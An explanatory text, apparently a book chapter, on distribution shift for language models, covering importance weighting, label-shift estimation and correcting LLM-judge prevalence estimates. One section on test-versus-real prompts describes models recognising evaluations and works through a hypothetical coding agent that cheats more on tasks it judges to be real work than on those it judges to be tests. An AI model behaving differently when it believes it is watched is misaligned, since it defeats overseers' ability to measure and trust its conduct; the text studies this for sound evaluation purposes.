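The causal direction reverses when y is the user's purpose. Someone who wants to commit fraud has that aim before typing anything, and the aim shapes the prompt. If more such people arrive and write the same kinds of prompts as earlier ones did, that is prior probability shift. But the labels for training a detector usually come from reviewers who read the prompts, so the prompt causes the label and the data is causal. Jin and colleagues put intent classification in their mixed group for this reason.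 The same column of a dataset can contain labels that record what the user meant and labels that record what a reviewer thought, and these two kinds of label require different assumptions about shift.

In a benchmark, the answer may also come before the question, which reverses the order in use. A test author often starts from a known answer and writes a question that leads to it, while a tenant who asks about notice periods doesn't know the answer. In the next-token view, neither the words so far nor the next word produces the other, because both come from the writer's plan for the sentence.

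### How recent surveys use the terms

Surveys of large models mostly reuse the three kinds of shift without specifying what x and y are. Yang and colleagues repeat the classical definitions. Their opening example is a model trained before 2023 that, when asked "Which team does Messi play for?", favours Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. In the answer view, this is a very clear case of concept shift because the question is short, people do repeat it, and it has one right answer. Their remarks on open-ended requests, in the chapter on uncertainty, explain why most prompts are not like this.

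In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) recognise only two kinds of shift, covariate shift and semantic (or concept) shift, and apply both to language models. They class unfamiliar vocabulary or style as covariate shift, and a negative word becoming slang for something good as concept shift. They report that language models withstand mild covariate shift because their training data is broad, but can fail abruptly when the input moves to another language or to specialised jargon. They also concede that the distinction may be "overly simplistic", since the two often occur together. They omit prior probability shift, the kind that matters most for estimating how common a rare harm is.

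Papers classify a new class, such as a topic that no user had raised before, under different types of shift. Tamang and colleagues treat it as semantic shift, while Valdenegro-Toro lists it under feature shift, which is equivalent to covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) correctly defines label shift as having a fixed P(x|y), but then uses a new class as an example, even though a class that never occurred in training has no earlier P(x|y) to hold fixed.

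*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) defines concept drift most broadly, as any change in the joint distribution, which makes the term a synonym for dataset shift. Its example is face recognition during the pandemic, when people began to wear masks. Masks changed how the faces looked but not whose they were, so this was covariate shift under the classical definitions.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) is the most practical of the group. It begins with the usual contrast between data drift and concept drift, then lists what makes a deployed feature unstable: new model versions, edited prompt templates, and changes to the retrieval system and its documents. Most of these are changes to the product itself, which neither term was meant to describe.

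### Where the division helps and where it misleads

Covariate, prior probability and concept shift remain exactly defined wherever the labels are fixed. The labels are fixed in the classifier view, and in the grading view once a team has settled on a grading rule. Much monitoring takes one of these forms, including moderation filters and LLM judges.

Covariate shift and concept shift also need different repairs. Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift the easiest kind to handle without more training, whereas a change in p(y|x) requires either an updated model or an extra marker in the input to indicate which rule applies. If the chatbot meets unfamiliar wording about tenancies, it needs more varied examples, and old examples with correct answers still help. After a change from 30 to 60 days, it needs the new fact, and old examples with the 30-day answer do harm.

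To call a change "covariate shift" is to say that the inputs have changed but the right answer to each input has not. Logs can show that the inputs have changed, but it is usually an assumption that the right answers have stayed the same, and the name makes that assumption easy to forget.

Suppose a team graded 1,000 conversations in June. Fifty were about notice periods, and 48 of those got a good grade. Of the other 950, 855 did, so the overall rate was about 90 percent. In July, notice periods make up 40 percent of the traffic. The team calls this covariate shift and reweights its June grades to match the new mix, which gives 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.90, or about 92 percent. But the model still gives every tenant the answer "30 days", which is now wrong, so the true rate is 0.6 × 0.90, or 54 percent.

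## Covariate shift: when the prompts change

The team that reweighted its June grades to match July's traffic was using importance weighting, a standard statistical method. Its estimate was wrong because the right answer about notice periods had changed. When the right answers stay the same, importance weighting can estimate how well a model handles its new prompts from the existing grades alone.

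### Reweighting old grades

Write P_train(x) for how often an input occurs in the labelled data (here, the graded conversations) and P_use(x) for how often it occurs in use. Under covariate shift P(y|x) is the same in both, so the expected loss in use is

R_use = Σ L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) P_use(x), summed over all pairs (x, y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by P_train(x) gives

R_use = Σ w(x) L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) P_train(x), where w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

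The labelled data have the joint distribution P(y|x) P_train(x), so the right-hand side is the average of w(x) times the loss over those data. The ratio w(x) is called the importance weight. If an input is three times as common in use as in the labelled data, its loss counts three times. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that the unweighted average is a biased estimate of the loss in use, while the weighted average is unbiased if the analyst knows the true weights.

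Suppose a team grades 1,000 responses at a time when coding makes up 20 percent of the traffic. The model fails on 60 of the 200 coding prompts (30 percent) and on 80 of the other 800 (10 percent), so its overall error rate is 14 percent. Coding then grows to 60 percent of the traffic, with the same kinds of coding prompts as before. (Storkey's "source component shift" covers this case too, since two sources of prompts have changed their proportions.) The weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for coding prompts and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the rest, and the new estimate is

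(60 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.22

The error rate has gone from 14 to 22 percent although the model and all the right answers are the same as before.

This estimate is less precise than the old one because it depends heavily on only 200 coding prompts. A chapter by Arthur Gretton, Alex Smola and others in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the effective sample size as n²/Σw². In the example, Σw² is 200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25 = 2,000, so the 1,000 grades give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size falls much further if the prompts that became common were once rare. Had coding been 1 percent of the graded sample, each coding prompt would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28.

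Analysts often cap the largest weights for this reason. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up learning in kernel regression, a flexible method of curve fitting. But a cap introduces bias. In the last example, capping the weights at 10 and rescaling them to average 1 raises the effective sample size from 28 to about 215, but the estimated error rate drops from 22 percent back to 14 percent.

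For real prompts, the analyst also has to estimate the weights. Gretton and the others point out that estimating both distributions and dividing one by the other is unreliable, because a small error in a small P_train(x) produces a large error in the weight. Their method, kernel mean matching, describes each input by a set of features and chooses weights without estimating either distribution. The weights bring the weighted average of the labelled data's features as close as possible to the average for the data in use. With the single feature "is this a coding prompt?", the method would give coding prompts an average weight of 3 and the others 0.5.

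A single feature may be too coarse. Suppose half of the graded coding prompts asked for short scripts, with an error rate of 20 percent, and the other half asked for debugging help, with an error rate of 40 percent. If debugging now makes up 90 percent of the coding prompts, the coding error rate is 38 percent and the overall rate is about 27 percent, not 22. This is still covariate shift, but an analyst who only counts coding prompts will miss the change within them.

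### Kinds of prompt that nobody has graded

The derivation divides by P_train(x), so it works only if the support of P_use lies within the support of P_train, meaning that every input that occurs in use can also occur in the labelled data. Gretton and colleagues write that otherwise reweighting is impossible and the loss in use could differ from the estimate by any amount.

Suppose users start attaching spreadsheets, and conversations with spreadsheets soon make up 10 percent of the traffic. None of the graded conversations include a spreadsheet, so there are no old grades to weight more heavily. If the error rate on the other 90 percent is 22 percent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 19.8 percent (no errors on spreadsheets) to 29.8 percent (nothing but errors). Only new grades or an assumption about the spreadsheet conversations can narrow this range.

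Taken literally, the condition fails for most long prompts, since an exact prompt hardly ever occurs twice. In the closing discussion of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, Shai Ben-David argues that if no input occurs in both samples, the covariate shift assumption is "practically vacuous" without some restriction on the rule linking inputs to labels.

The coding example contains such a restriction, because sorting prompts into two groups assumes that an old coding prompt can stand in for a new one. Broad groups make the supports overlap but hide changes like the one towards debugging. If the team divided the prompts more finely, it could see those changes, but each group would have few old grades and some would have none.

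### Does a flexible model need the correction?

Developers can use the weights in training as well as in evaluating a finished model. They multiply each example's loss by w(x), so that the inputs the model will see in deployment count for more. Whether this helps depends on whether the model can represent the true P(y|x).

Storkey's argument is that a correct conditional model needs no correction. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation, which he credits to Shimodaira. Take the log loss, −log p(y|x), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the label that occurred. Let p* be the true conditional distribution and p_θ the model's. For any input x,

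E[−log p_θ(y|x)] − E[−log p*(y|x)] = KL(p* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are the same. The true distribution therefore has the lowest expected loss at every input separately, so it also has the lowest average loss, however often each input occurs.

Shimodaira's argument for weighting concerns misspecified models, which cannot represent the true relation between inputs and outputs. Such a model must make errors on some inputs, and which errors are best to accept depends on how common each input is. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the model can only fit straight lines. The three inputs make up 45, 45 and 10 percent of the data in training, and 10, 45 and 45 percent in use.

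| | Prediction at 0 (truth 0) | Prediction at 1 (truth 1) | Prediction at 2 (truth 4) | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line | −0.21 | 1.42 | 3.05 | 0.49 |
| Weighted line | −0.95 | 1.42 | 3.79 | 0.19 |

Weighting makes the model less accurate at 0, which has become rare, in order to make it more accurate at 2. If the model could fit a parabola, the weighted and unweighted fits would both be exact, and the weights would make no difference.

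With noisy data, weighting a correct model can even do harm, because it lowers the effective sample size and there is no bias to remove. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that if the model class contains the truth, and under some technical conditions, no method can beat ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The excess loss in use shrinks in proportion to

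Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training examples. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for training and use, which record how much a typical input of each kind reveals about the model's parameters. If a model has one parameter for coding prompts and another for everything else, the trace in the coding example is 0.6/0.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 3.5. Without a shift it would be 2. So covariate shift can hurt even a correctly specified model, which in this example would need 75 percent more data to do equally well. The remedy is more data, though, and no choice of weights can replace it.

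Ge and colleagues argue that large models are so expressive that they can approximate nearly any true distribution, in which case Storkey's argument would apply to language models. Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious. They show that even very flexible models can be misspecified, for example if the model class contains only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. Unweighted kernel regression then finds the best approximation for the training inputs, and weighting is needed to find the best one for the inputs in use. They agree that extra capacity narrows the gap between the two.

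Experiments suggest that importance weighting may do little for neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced a network early in training, but that the influence faded once the network could separate the classes in its training data. This makes sense, since tripling a loss that is already near zero barely changes the total. L2 regularisation and batch normalisation restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. According to later theory described in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect the margin between the classes and the balance between the old and new data.

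A large pretrained model can probably represent the right answers, as Storkey's argument requires, but it may not have learned them. Its training data may hold very few examples of a particular kind of prompt, and developers often fine-tune only a small part of the model. I_S is then small where I_T is large. If a chatbot does badly on a new kind of prompt, collecting examples of that kind is more likely to help than giving more weight to old ones.

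Even for a good model, an unweighted error rate describes performance on the old traffic. Masashi Sugiyama points out in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume that when a developer compares candidate models, including ones that are too simple, the comparison is biased under covariate shift unless it uses weights.

### How much real prompts shift

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, provide the most direct evidence on whether changes in prompts matter for language models. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for consent to the use of their data. They kept the first prompt and first response from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

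- by time, into twelve equal blocks that they call months
- by user group, according to how early people started and how many prompts a day they sent, with IP addresses standing in for people
- by location, with nine places that include California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo

These divisions gave 192 pairings of training prompts with later or different prompts. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 sets of prompts, producing 81 models. In each pairing, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer to each.

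The main measure of distance between the sets of prompts was MAUVE, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers, groups similar prompts into clusters, and compares how often prompts from each set fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the sets are very alike, and near 0 means they barely overlap. The Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as a random old prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures the overlap in short sequences of words.

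| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | | | |

The prompts clearly shifted. Two random samples of WildChat score 0.96 on MAUVE, and every other kind of split scores far lower. A fourth measure, perplexity, reflects how poorly a model fine-tuned on the old prompts predicts the new ones, and it barely changed. It was slightly lower for splits by user group than for random splits, so an alarm based on perplexity would have missed that shift. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts were hard for them to predict.

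They also read 90 pairs of contrasting prompts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, and that people who sent many prompts often reused a template. One Paris prompt is in French even though the study was limited to English, so part of the distance between locations may be due to language.

In the abstract, "large performance drops (73% average loss)" means that the mismatched models lost an average of 73 percent of their comparisons with the oracles, not that quality fell by 73 percent. Two equally good models that tie 16 percent of the time would each lose 42 percent. On the split over time, the mismatched models came close to that, losing 44 percent of comparisons and winning 37 percent. On the other two splits, they won only one or two comparisons in a hundred.

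The distance between prompts did not predict the loss rate across the three kinds of split. User groups differed the least by MAUVE, but their loss rate was about twice that of time splits. The prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time splits, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77 percent of its comparisons on California's. Distance predicted the loss rate better within one kind of split. As the lag between training and testing grew, both the distance and the loss rate tended to rise, and the Tokyo model's 77 percent loss rate was below the 88 percent average for location splits.

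The mismatch arises partly because the training sets in the time splits overlap. For a test on month 5, the oracle was trained on months 0 to 5 and the comparison model on months 0 to 2, so about half of the oracle's data came from the same months as the comparison model's. In the user-group and location splits, the two models' training data had no source in common. The loss rate over time therefore understates what a fully matched model would gain.

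The mismatched models almost never won on the other splits. A likely cause is that each oracle had trained on other prompts from the people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but a person who reuses a template leaves many near-copies. Overlap alone does not explain the result, and neither does better training data from some groups, because every group took both roles. If heavy users' data produced a stronger model, that model would do well as both oracle and challenger, and the advantage would cancel out. If familiarity with the writers is the explanation, much of the loss comes from unfamiliar individuals, and dividing them by location or habits matters less than it appears.

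The judging may also have contributed. GPT-4o was the only judge, and Seegmiller and Preum do not report swapping the order of the two answers, although language-model judges can favour one position. But such a bias should have distorted the time results as well, and those were fairly even. Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between random splits but not the loss rate, so their results do not show how often a model loses to an oracle when there is no shift.

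The results are only suggestive for a large commercial chatbot. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and each model learned from at most 10,000 prompts by adjusting a small set of added parameters. A developer with millions of users would train on all groups and places together. The study is more relevant to a smaller company, such as one that tunes an open model on its first customers' requests and then gains a different kind of customer. Using a larger model did not help within the range tested, since the 14-billion-parameter model lost to its user-group oracles slightly more often (89 percent) than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did (88 percent).

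### The same facts in new words

In LENS, different people asked for different things. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, studied a narrower change, in which only the wording of a passage differs. They took questions about Wikipedia passages from six datasets and replaced the passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer. They then measured how similar each version was to the article on the same subject in the model's training data. The question and the right answer stay fixed, so this is a very pure form of covariate shift.

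Models answered less accurately when the passages were less similar to their training text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 71.1 percent on the most similar passages and 12.5 percent on the least similar. Human readers, tested on four of the datasets, showed no consistent decline, so the edits had not simply ruined the passages. The effect on the models was weaker for questions that require several steps of reasoning, and it remained when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

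A score of 12.5 percent is far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The way Wu and colleagues filtered the questions can explain this. They dropped every question that a model answered correctly without the passage, to make sure that the passage mattered. The remaining yes-or-no questions are those where the model's first guess is wrong, so a model that ignores an unfamiliar passage and sticks to its guess scores close to zero. The low score is evidence that the model stopped using the passage, but it does not measure the accuracy a user would see on ordinary questions.

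Seegmiller and Preum cite Wu and colleagues as finding that reading comprehension declines by up to 70 percent. That number seems to come from the paper's reported slopes, some of which exceed 70. A slope of 70 means accuracy falls by about 7 percentage points for each 0.1 drop in similarity.

Wu and colleagues chose the eight models, which had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, because their training data are public. Running the same test on a leading commercial model would require its training corpus, which only its developer has. Larger models may well handle unfamiliar wording better, but neither this study nor LENS can confirm that.

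### When the test prompts differ from real ones

Developers usually test a model before release on prompts that they or other researchers wrote, so covariate shift is present from the first day of real use. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes one large difference. Conversation logs show that users often leave out details of what they want, while most tests give complete instructions in a single message. If a test contains no incomplete requests, the support condition fails, so reweighting the test results cannot estimate how a model handles such requests.

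A more awkward difference arises if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official expert review, says that this has become more common. The cues that reveal a test are part of the input, x. If the model's behaviour depends on them, the test measures behaviour on inputs that rarely occur in use.

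Suppose a coding agent cheats on 1 percent of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5 percent of those it classifies as real work. It correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 test tasks and all real work. Its measured cheating rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 percent, but its rate in deployment is 5 percent. Matching the test tasks to real traffic by topic, length or language would not close this gap, because the agent would still cheat less on the tasks it classified as tests.

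Importance weighting could in principle recover the right figure. Giving the 800 recognised tasks a weight of 0 and the other 200 a weight of 5 yields 5 percent, with an effective sample size of 200. But the analyst has to know which tasks the model recognised. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that a task looks like a test, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. If the model recognises all 1,000 tasks, the supports of the test and deployment distributions no longer overlap, and reweighting cannot recover the figure.

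Tests built from logged conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests and more of the vague requests that real users make. But the users in those conversations were reacting to an earlier model, so a new model would probably have received different messages after its first reply.

### When a model's outputs become its inputs

In a long conversation, each new input contains the model's own earlier replies. An autonomous agent also reads files it has edited and the output of commands it has run. An early mistake therefore changes P(x) for every later step. A coding agent that invents a function name at step 3 may find that name in its own file at step 10 and build on it.

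Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, which concerns programs that learn by copying an expert, such as a driver. The program trains on situations that the expert got into. Suppose it errs with probability ε in such situations. One error can take it into a situation that the expert never faced, such as the edge of the road, where its training is no guide and it may go on making errors until the end. A first error at step t of T can then cost up to T − t + 1 errors. Summing over the steps gives at most

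ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

so the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a program that recovered at once would make 0.1 errors on average, while one that never recovered would make about 5. Over 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and about 19.

This is a worst case, and the number of errors depends on how quickly the program recovers. If it recovers five steps after each error, it makes about 0.5 errors in 100 steps, and the number grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the program in several rounds on situations its own choices had led to. Reinforcement learning does something similar when a language model attempts whole tasks and is rewarded for the results, because the training inputs then include the model's own mistakes.

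*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested how well language models recover from errors, using 15 models, including the leading ones of the time, and six kinds of task. Each model received the instructions either all in one message or piece by piece from a simulated user. Performance was 39 percent lower on average in the piecemeal conversations (a chart in the same paper gives 35 percent). The models' best-case results fell somewhat, but most of the decline came from lower reliability, meaning a wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task. They tended to guess the missing details early, propose a full solution too soon, and keep relying on it as new information arrived. This looks like the slow recovery that makes errors pile up in Ross and Bagnell's analysis.

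*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the lost performance to a gap between what users write and how models interpret it. Many real users would correct a model that had made a wrong assumption, but the simulated users did not. When the researchers added a "mediator" that rewrote the user's messages to make the intention explicit, the models recovered much of the lost performance, which is good evidence that they did not lack the ability to do the tasks. It doesn't rule out the effect of the models' own outputs, because a clear restatement of the request also makes it easier for a model to drop a bad early guess.

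Importance weighting also fails for long conversations. Suppose a team uses grades from an old model's conversations to estimate how a new model would do. To weight each conversation, the team divides each reply's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios across all turns. If each turn halves the effective sample size, as the rise in coding did, and the ratios are independent, ten turns reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An initial 1,000 graded conversations then give an effective sample size of about one. The team would learn far more by having the new model hold some conversations and grading those.

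## Prior probability shift: when the mix of classes changes

An analyst can correct for prior probability shift with one weight per class, because the mix of inputs within each class stays the same and only the classes' shares change. If harmful requests double from 5 to 10 percent of the traffic, every harmful example gets a weight of 2. Correcting for covariate shift requires a weight for every kind of input.

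The concept of prior probability shift can be applied to a deployed language model when a classifier or an LLM judge sorts the model's traffic into classes, such as harmful and harmless conversations. The conversation is then x and its true class is y. Free-text responses such as essays, code and advice have no fixed list of classes, so there is no class share to track.

### Correcting a score for new class shares

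Suppose a company trains a harm classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, so that it sees enough examples of the rare class. For each conversation, the classifier outputs a probability of harm. Bayes' rule gives that probability in training and in use:

P_train(y|x) = P(x|y) P_train(y) / P_train(x)

P_use(y|x) = P(x|y) P_use(y) / P_use(x)

P(x|y) has no subscript because prior probability shift leaves it unchanged. Dividing the second equation by the first removes it:

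P_use(y|x) = P_train(y|x) × P_use(y)/P_train(y) × P_train(x)/P_use(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. It is enough to multiply each class's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. (This rule turns the fraud filter's 0.67 into 0.89 when fraud rises from 20 to 50 percent.)

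The correction can be large. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations gives a conversation a 0.9 probability of harm, but only 1 percent of real traffic is harmful, the two products are 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 for harmful and 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198 for harmless. The corrected probability of harm is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 8 percent. The classifier would have to output 0.99 for the corrected probability to reach 50 percent.

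### Estimating the shares without labels

Usually nobody knows the new shares. One way to estimate them uses the classifier's error rates. Take a judge that flags 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If π is the prevalence, meaning the true share of harmful conversations, then

P(flag) = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

The team can read P(flag) from its logs and solve for π:

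π = (P(flag) − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

When the judge flags 13.5 percent of the traffic, π is 0.085/0.85, or 10 percent.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. A confusion matrix records how often a classifier assigns each label to examples of each true class, which gives one equation per label. Saerens and colleagues described this as the standard procedure in 2002. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved guarantees for a version that has four steps:

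1. Run the classifier on labelled examples and record P_train(ŷ,y), how often each predicted class ŷ occurs together with each true class y.
2. Run it on unlabelled data from use and record P_use(ŷ), how often it predicts each class.
3. Solve P_use(ŷ) = Σ P_train(ŷ,y) w(y), summed over the true classes, for the weights w(y) = P_use(y)/P_train(y).
4. Multiply each weight by the old class share to get the new share, or use the weights to retrain the classifier.

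The method depends on three assumptions. P(x|y) must be the same in both periods. Every class that occurs in use must also occur in the labelled data, so the method can't count a new form of misuse. The confusion matrix must also be invertible. If the classifier gives malware and legitimate security research the same labels at the same rates, for example, the matrix isn't invertible and the method can't estimate their separate shares.

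The method can still work when the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, because the confusion matrix records its errors whatever their cause. This is useful for prompted language models, which can favour certain labels regardless of the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this bias in GPT-3, and *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) still found it across ten models.

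Lipton and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In August, 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia and the program predicts it for about 0.1 percent. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5 percent, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is higher. The equation above shows why. Since the program flagged only 0.1 percent of patients in August, false alarms can account for almost none of January's 5 percent. If it catches only half of the real cases, the true rate in January is about 10 percent. The harm judge instead overestimates the rate of harm when harm is rare, because most of its mistakes are false alarms.

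Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final decisions. The method is an instance of the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, and its first estimate of the class shares is the shares in the training data. Each round corrects every probability by Bayes' rule using the current estimate, then averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. This repeats until the estimate stops changing.

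Suppose the starting guess for the judge above is 50 percent, the share of harmful conversations in a balanced training set. A flagged conversation then has a 95 percent probability of being harmful, and an unflagged one has a 10 percent probability. With 13.5 percent of the traffic flagged, the average probability across all traffic is about 21 percent, which becomes the next guess. The next rounds give 14, 11 and 11 percent, and the guesses settle at 10 percent, the same answer as before.

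This method also assumes that P(x|y) is unchanged, and it requires the scores to be close to the true probabilities under training conditions. A language model's stated confidence, such as "90 percent sure", may not be that accurate, so the confusion-matrix method is usually safer for LLM judges. With P(x|y) fixed, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the class shares, so any local maximum is also the global one. The warning from Saerens and colleagues that EM can stop at a local maximum is therefore not a concern here.

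They compared the two methods on artificial data. A neural network learned from equal numbers of two classes and then classified test sets with other proportions. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

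Both methods pull the estimates towards 50 percent, and the confusion matrix does so more strongly. The likely reason is that Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the network's own training examples, where it made fewer mistakes than on new ones. At a true share of 10 percent, the network classified about 90 percent of new cases correctly. If its error rate was the same for both classes, it put about 18 percent of cases in class 1, so the corrected estimate of 18.1 percent was almost the same as the uncorrected one. The matrix should come from labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on.

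Even these rough estimates improved the network's decisions. When the true share was 10 percent, the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, and the confusion-matrix estimate raised it to 93.1 percent. Using the true shares gave 94.0 percent.

Both papers also include a test for whether the class shares have changed. Saerens and colleagues compare how well the old and new shares fit the data. Their test detected a change in all ten runs at every altered share, and in none of the runs where the share was still 50 percent. Lipton and colleagues compare the distribution of the classifier's predictions on the old and new data. Under their three assumptions, that distribution changes if and only if the class shares do.

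### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are right depends on the prevalence as well as on the judge. For every 10,000 conversations, the judge that catches 90 percent of harmful cases and flags 5 percent of harmless ones produces the following:

| True rate of harm | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Share of traffic flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
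| 10% | 900 | 450 | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 5.1% | 2% |

When harmful conversations fall from 10 to 1 percent of the traffic, the share of flags that are correct falls from two thirds to 15 percent. The judge's error rates have not changed, though reviewers might conclude that it has got worse. The number of flags falls by only a little more than half, even though harm has fallen by nine tenths, because the judge still wrongly flags about 5 percent of the traffic.

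Near that floor, the estimate of π depends heavily on how precisely the team knows the false-flag rate. Let s be the share of harmful cases flagged (the sensitivity) and f the share of harmless cases flagged. One minus f is called the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance that in this notation reads

Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

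Here p is the share flagged among n conversations, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples that people labelled to measure the judge's error rates. With 200 of each and unlimited traffic, a harm rate estimate of 10 percent has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. An estimate of 1 percent has a margin of about 3.5 points, so the data are consistent with a true rate of zero or 4 percent.

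Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from f. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point at a true rate of 1 percent would take about 10,000 labelled harmless conversations, while labelling more harmful ones would barely help. Lee and colleagues propose that the team first label a small pilot sample of each class, then use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the classes.

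### Correcting the scores of LLM judges

Developers often use an LLM judge to score models and report the share of responses it marks as correct. Lee and colleagues point out that this raw score is biased unless the judge is perfect, and that the direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy. If a judge accepts 30 percent of incorrect responses and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. Such a judge also shrinks the differences between models. Two models that are right 60 and 80 percent of the time get raw scores of 66 and 78 percent.

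The remedy is the two-class equation above, known in epidemiology as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator from a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues add confidence intervals and report validating the method in simulations and on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark based on human comparisons of model responses. They also prove that the corrected score is less biased than the raw one once the labelled sample is large enough. For a judge that is right with probability q on both classes, the required sample size is proportional to 2q/(2q − 1)², so a judge with q = 0.55 needs about 39 times as many labels as one with q = 0.9.

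A weak judge makes the prevalence estimate less reliable because s − f is small and the variance formula divides by (s − f)². *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this case. If a judge flags 60 percent of harmful cases and 50 percent of harmless ones, an error of one percentage point in the measured flag rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence.

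Lee and colleagues say that their estimator remains unbiased when the labelled sample and the test data have different distributions, and that rival methods do not. One rival is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = harmful share in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample)

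Suppose half of the labelled sample is harmful, so the harm judge flags 47.5 percent of it. Only 10 percent of the traffic is harmful, so the judge flags 13.5 percent of it. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.5 + (0.135 − 0.475), or 16 percent. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 10 percent.

But the advantage holds only when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets of data. They are under prior probability shift, but not necessarily under other kinds of distribution shift. If the team instead labels a fresh random sample of current traffic, prediction-powered inference with a fixed λ is unbiased however badly the judge performs, so the better method depends on where the labels came from.

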